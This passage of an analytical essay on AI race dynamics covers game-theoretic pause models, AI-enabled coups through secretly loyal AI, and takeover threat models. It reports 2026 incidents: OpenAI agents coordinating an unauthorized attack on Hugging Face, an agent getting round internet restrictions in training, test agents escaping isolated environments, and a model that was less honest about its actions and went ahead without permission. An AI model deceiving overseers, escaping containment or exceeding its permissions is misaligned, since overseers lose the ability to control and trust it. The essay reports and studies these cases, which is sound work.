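When C is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the other country does. When C is 2, it is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which a country should race only if the other does. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the other country races. For equal countries, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when C is about 1.6, and pausing becomes better whatever the other country does when C is about 8.9.

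The country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning, it will pause alongside its rival once C is above 0.4, but the rival will do so only once C is above 2.8. By racing alone, the rival could raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62%. If the frontrunner is further ahead, it may pause even though its rival keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", because the frontrunner's caution gives the rival its opportunity.

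Pausing becomes more attractive as the winner's advantage shrinks. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, equal countries will pause together once C is above 0.8. So the doubts about whether superintelligence would bring lasting dominance also matter for whether countries could agree to stop.

The model's biggest weakness is how it defines a pause. Even if both countries pause, someone in the model still builds superintelligence and wins, and the result is perfectly safe. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. During a real moratorium, neither country would get the prize, and a country that cheated would have no competition, so the temptation to cheat could be stronger than it is in the model. But neither country would have lost, which might be worth a lot to the one that was behind.

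The result also depends on what leaders believe about the risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers, but a president may think the real figure is 1%. With that belief and the same boost from racing, equal countries would pause together only if C were above about 38. A leader who doubted that a catastrophe was possible would never pause for this reason.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing open letters, opinion polls, the first AI safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so they may be inclined to see the trend as more favorable than it is.

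Even with the right beliefs, each country would need to know that the other had paused, and the model doesn't cover how to check. It also ends when the first superintelligence appears, although the loser might still build its own and cause the catastrophe that the winner had avoided. Still, the model counters the claim that a country always does better by racing, which is true only if the catastrophe is unlikely or not much worse than losing.

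### AI-enabled coups

A country could win the race safely and still end up under the control of a few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that very capable AI would make this possible even in established democracies.

People who want to seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse. When hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and police, future plotters might not need anyone's help.

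Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person instead of to the law.
- The leaders of an AI project build in a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

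One reply is that armies still consist of people, and chatbots can't make arrests. This is a good reason to think the first two routes are not possible yet, but it is a weaker objection to the third, which could start with hacking and political advice. The evidence on persuasion is mildly reassuring about the third route, because most of the effect of talking to a persuasive AI fades within months.

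Another reply is that an AI could refuse to help. A model that reliably obeyed the law might be a better safeguard than a frightened 19-year-old soldier. But whoever trained it to obey the law could retrain it to obey someone else. The safeguard works only if no small group can change the training without others finding out.

A comment on the paper's LessWrong page discusses how human coups relate to AI takeovers. If an AI seized a country for someone and then handed over power, that would be some evidence that people could control such systems. But anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with enormous power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, so an AI with its own aims could seize power for itself. If that is right, preventing coups also helps prevent AI takeover.

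The paper recommends rules against using AI for such purposes, inspections for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not disable a whole army. This requires several companies to stay near the frontier.

### One leader or several

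Several leading companies can check one another. If one of them tried to seize power, the government could use another company's AI to detect and resist the attempt. If one discovered that its models were deceiving their users, outsiders could look for the same problem in a rival's models. But competition also gives the companies a reason to neglect safety, as Armstrong's model of an AI race shows.

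A company far ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a model, but if its leaders are dishonest or simply wrong, nobody else has a system good enough to stop them. The company might also be careless even without pressure from rivals. NASA had no competitor in launching the space shuttle, but it still lost *Challenger* in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold.

How easily one person could misuse a powerful AI depends on who can give it orders, as well as on how many developers there are. If five companies each obey one person, any of those five people could try to become a dictator, although each would face four rivals. A single project could be harder to misuse if retraining its AI required the agreement of the company, a court and an outside inspector. Similarly, no American missile officer can launch a missile alone.

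Having a few developers under common safety rules, with several people at each who must approve the most dangerous uses, seems better than unrestricted competition or one company run by one person. This arrangement depends on someone enforcing the rules. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That could reduce the pressure on those three to cut corners, but it would not bind Chinese developers, and the companies would be helping to write their own rules.

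### A race that nobody wins

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing to its rival, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI. If the AI escaped human control, they say, it would win the race and all of humanity would lose.

Developers train a model by rewarding it for doing what they want, but many different goals can produce the same behavior. A model might be honest because it values honesty, or because it has learned that its trainers check. The difference may show only once the model is in use and nobody is checking. Today's best models can often detect when people are testing them, which makes the difference harder to discover.

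Almost any goal is easier for an AI to achieve if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A superintelligence could therefore harm people without hating them, much as people who build a dam drown the ants in the valley without hating them. If it could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running, they might no longer be able to switch it off. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 40% of researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043.

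As Rendall and colleagues say, the first superintelligence might not behave this way. The link to racing is more straightforward. A race leaves less time to solve the problem, draws money and people away from safety research, and makes countries more secretive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should race to get a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety. A country two years ahead could spend one year checking its systems and still finish first. If it stopped instead, a less careful country might build powerful AI first, and the world would face the same danger with worse people in charge. With a lead, the United States could also press other countries to accept an international safety regime.

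Both race models support part of this view. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a big enough lead takes every precaution, and in Roussel's, a frontrunner becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows. But the leader has to survive long enough to use its lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack first, that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. The last objection applies to one administration, not to the strategy in general, but anyone who supports racing now has to consider the current government.

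Several American companies share the country's lead of about seven months over China, and they are only weeks apart. If one of them stopped for six months to work on safety, the others would pass it long before China did. To use the national lead for safety work, the government would have to slow all of them at once, which it has not tried to do.

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if a treaty fails, because no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A method for keeping AI under control could be just as useful to both sides. It would also help a country that is behind build powerful AI with more confidence, so it might not slow the race.

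### What happened when OpenAI tried to stop

The best evidence on how much control developers have comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face that nobody had authorized. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

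Cotra's figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and OpenAI could still shut down the affected kinds of work afterward. But the company limited the outside investigation to a single week of the two-month episode and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Members of Congress have since proposed independent oversight and a legal way to shut down dangerous models. For now, it is mainly up to the company paying for a training run to decide whether to stop it.

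OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely, which takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. The company made the trade that Armstrong's model describes, giving up speed for safety, while its rivals kept going.

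Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That could be true, but Anthropic has reported smaller incidents with its own agents, and it had a commercial reason to continue.

Under the new rules, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff were then supposed to stop the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On September 20, an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

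OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company restarted training on October 1 without live internet access. OpenAI's test agents later found more ways out of their isolated environments, and the company says it has fixed those flaws.

In November, the company introduced Control Room, a system for halting research jobs. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop the job, Control Room withdraws that permission, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses permission (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

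This is an improvement, because stopping a job no longer depends on the job's own software. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program gives the order, and in September people took hours to give it. Control Room also can't stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. The monitors rely partly on what models write while they reason, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this does not always reveal what the models are trying to do.

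Around the end of September, OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate. Because its Claude Opus 5.5 had a clear lead, Anthropic could hold back any stronger model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own model or someone else caught up.

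Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed Opus 5.5 by the middle of November, so a careful lab in the lead would have had about a month and a half to spend on safety before losing first place.
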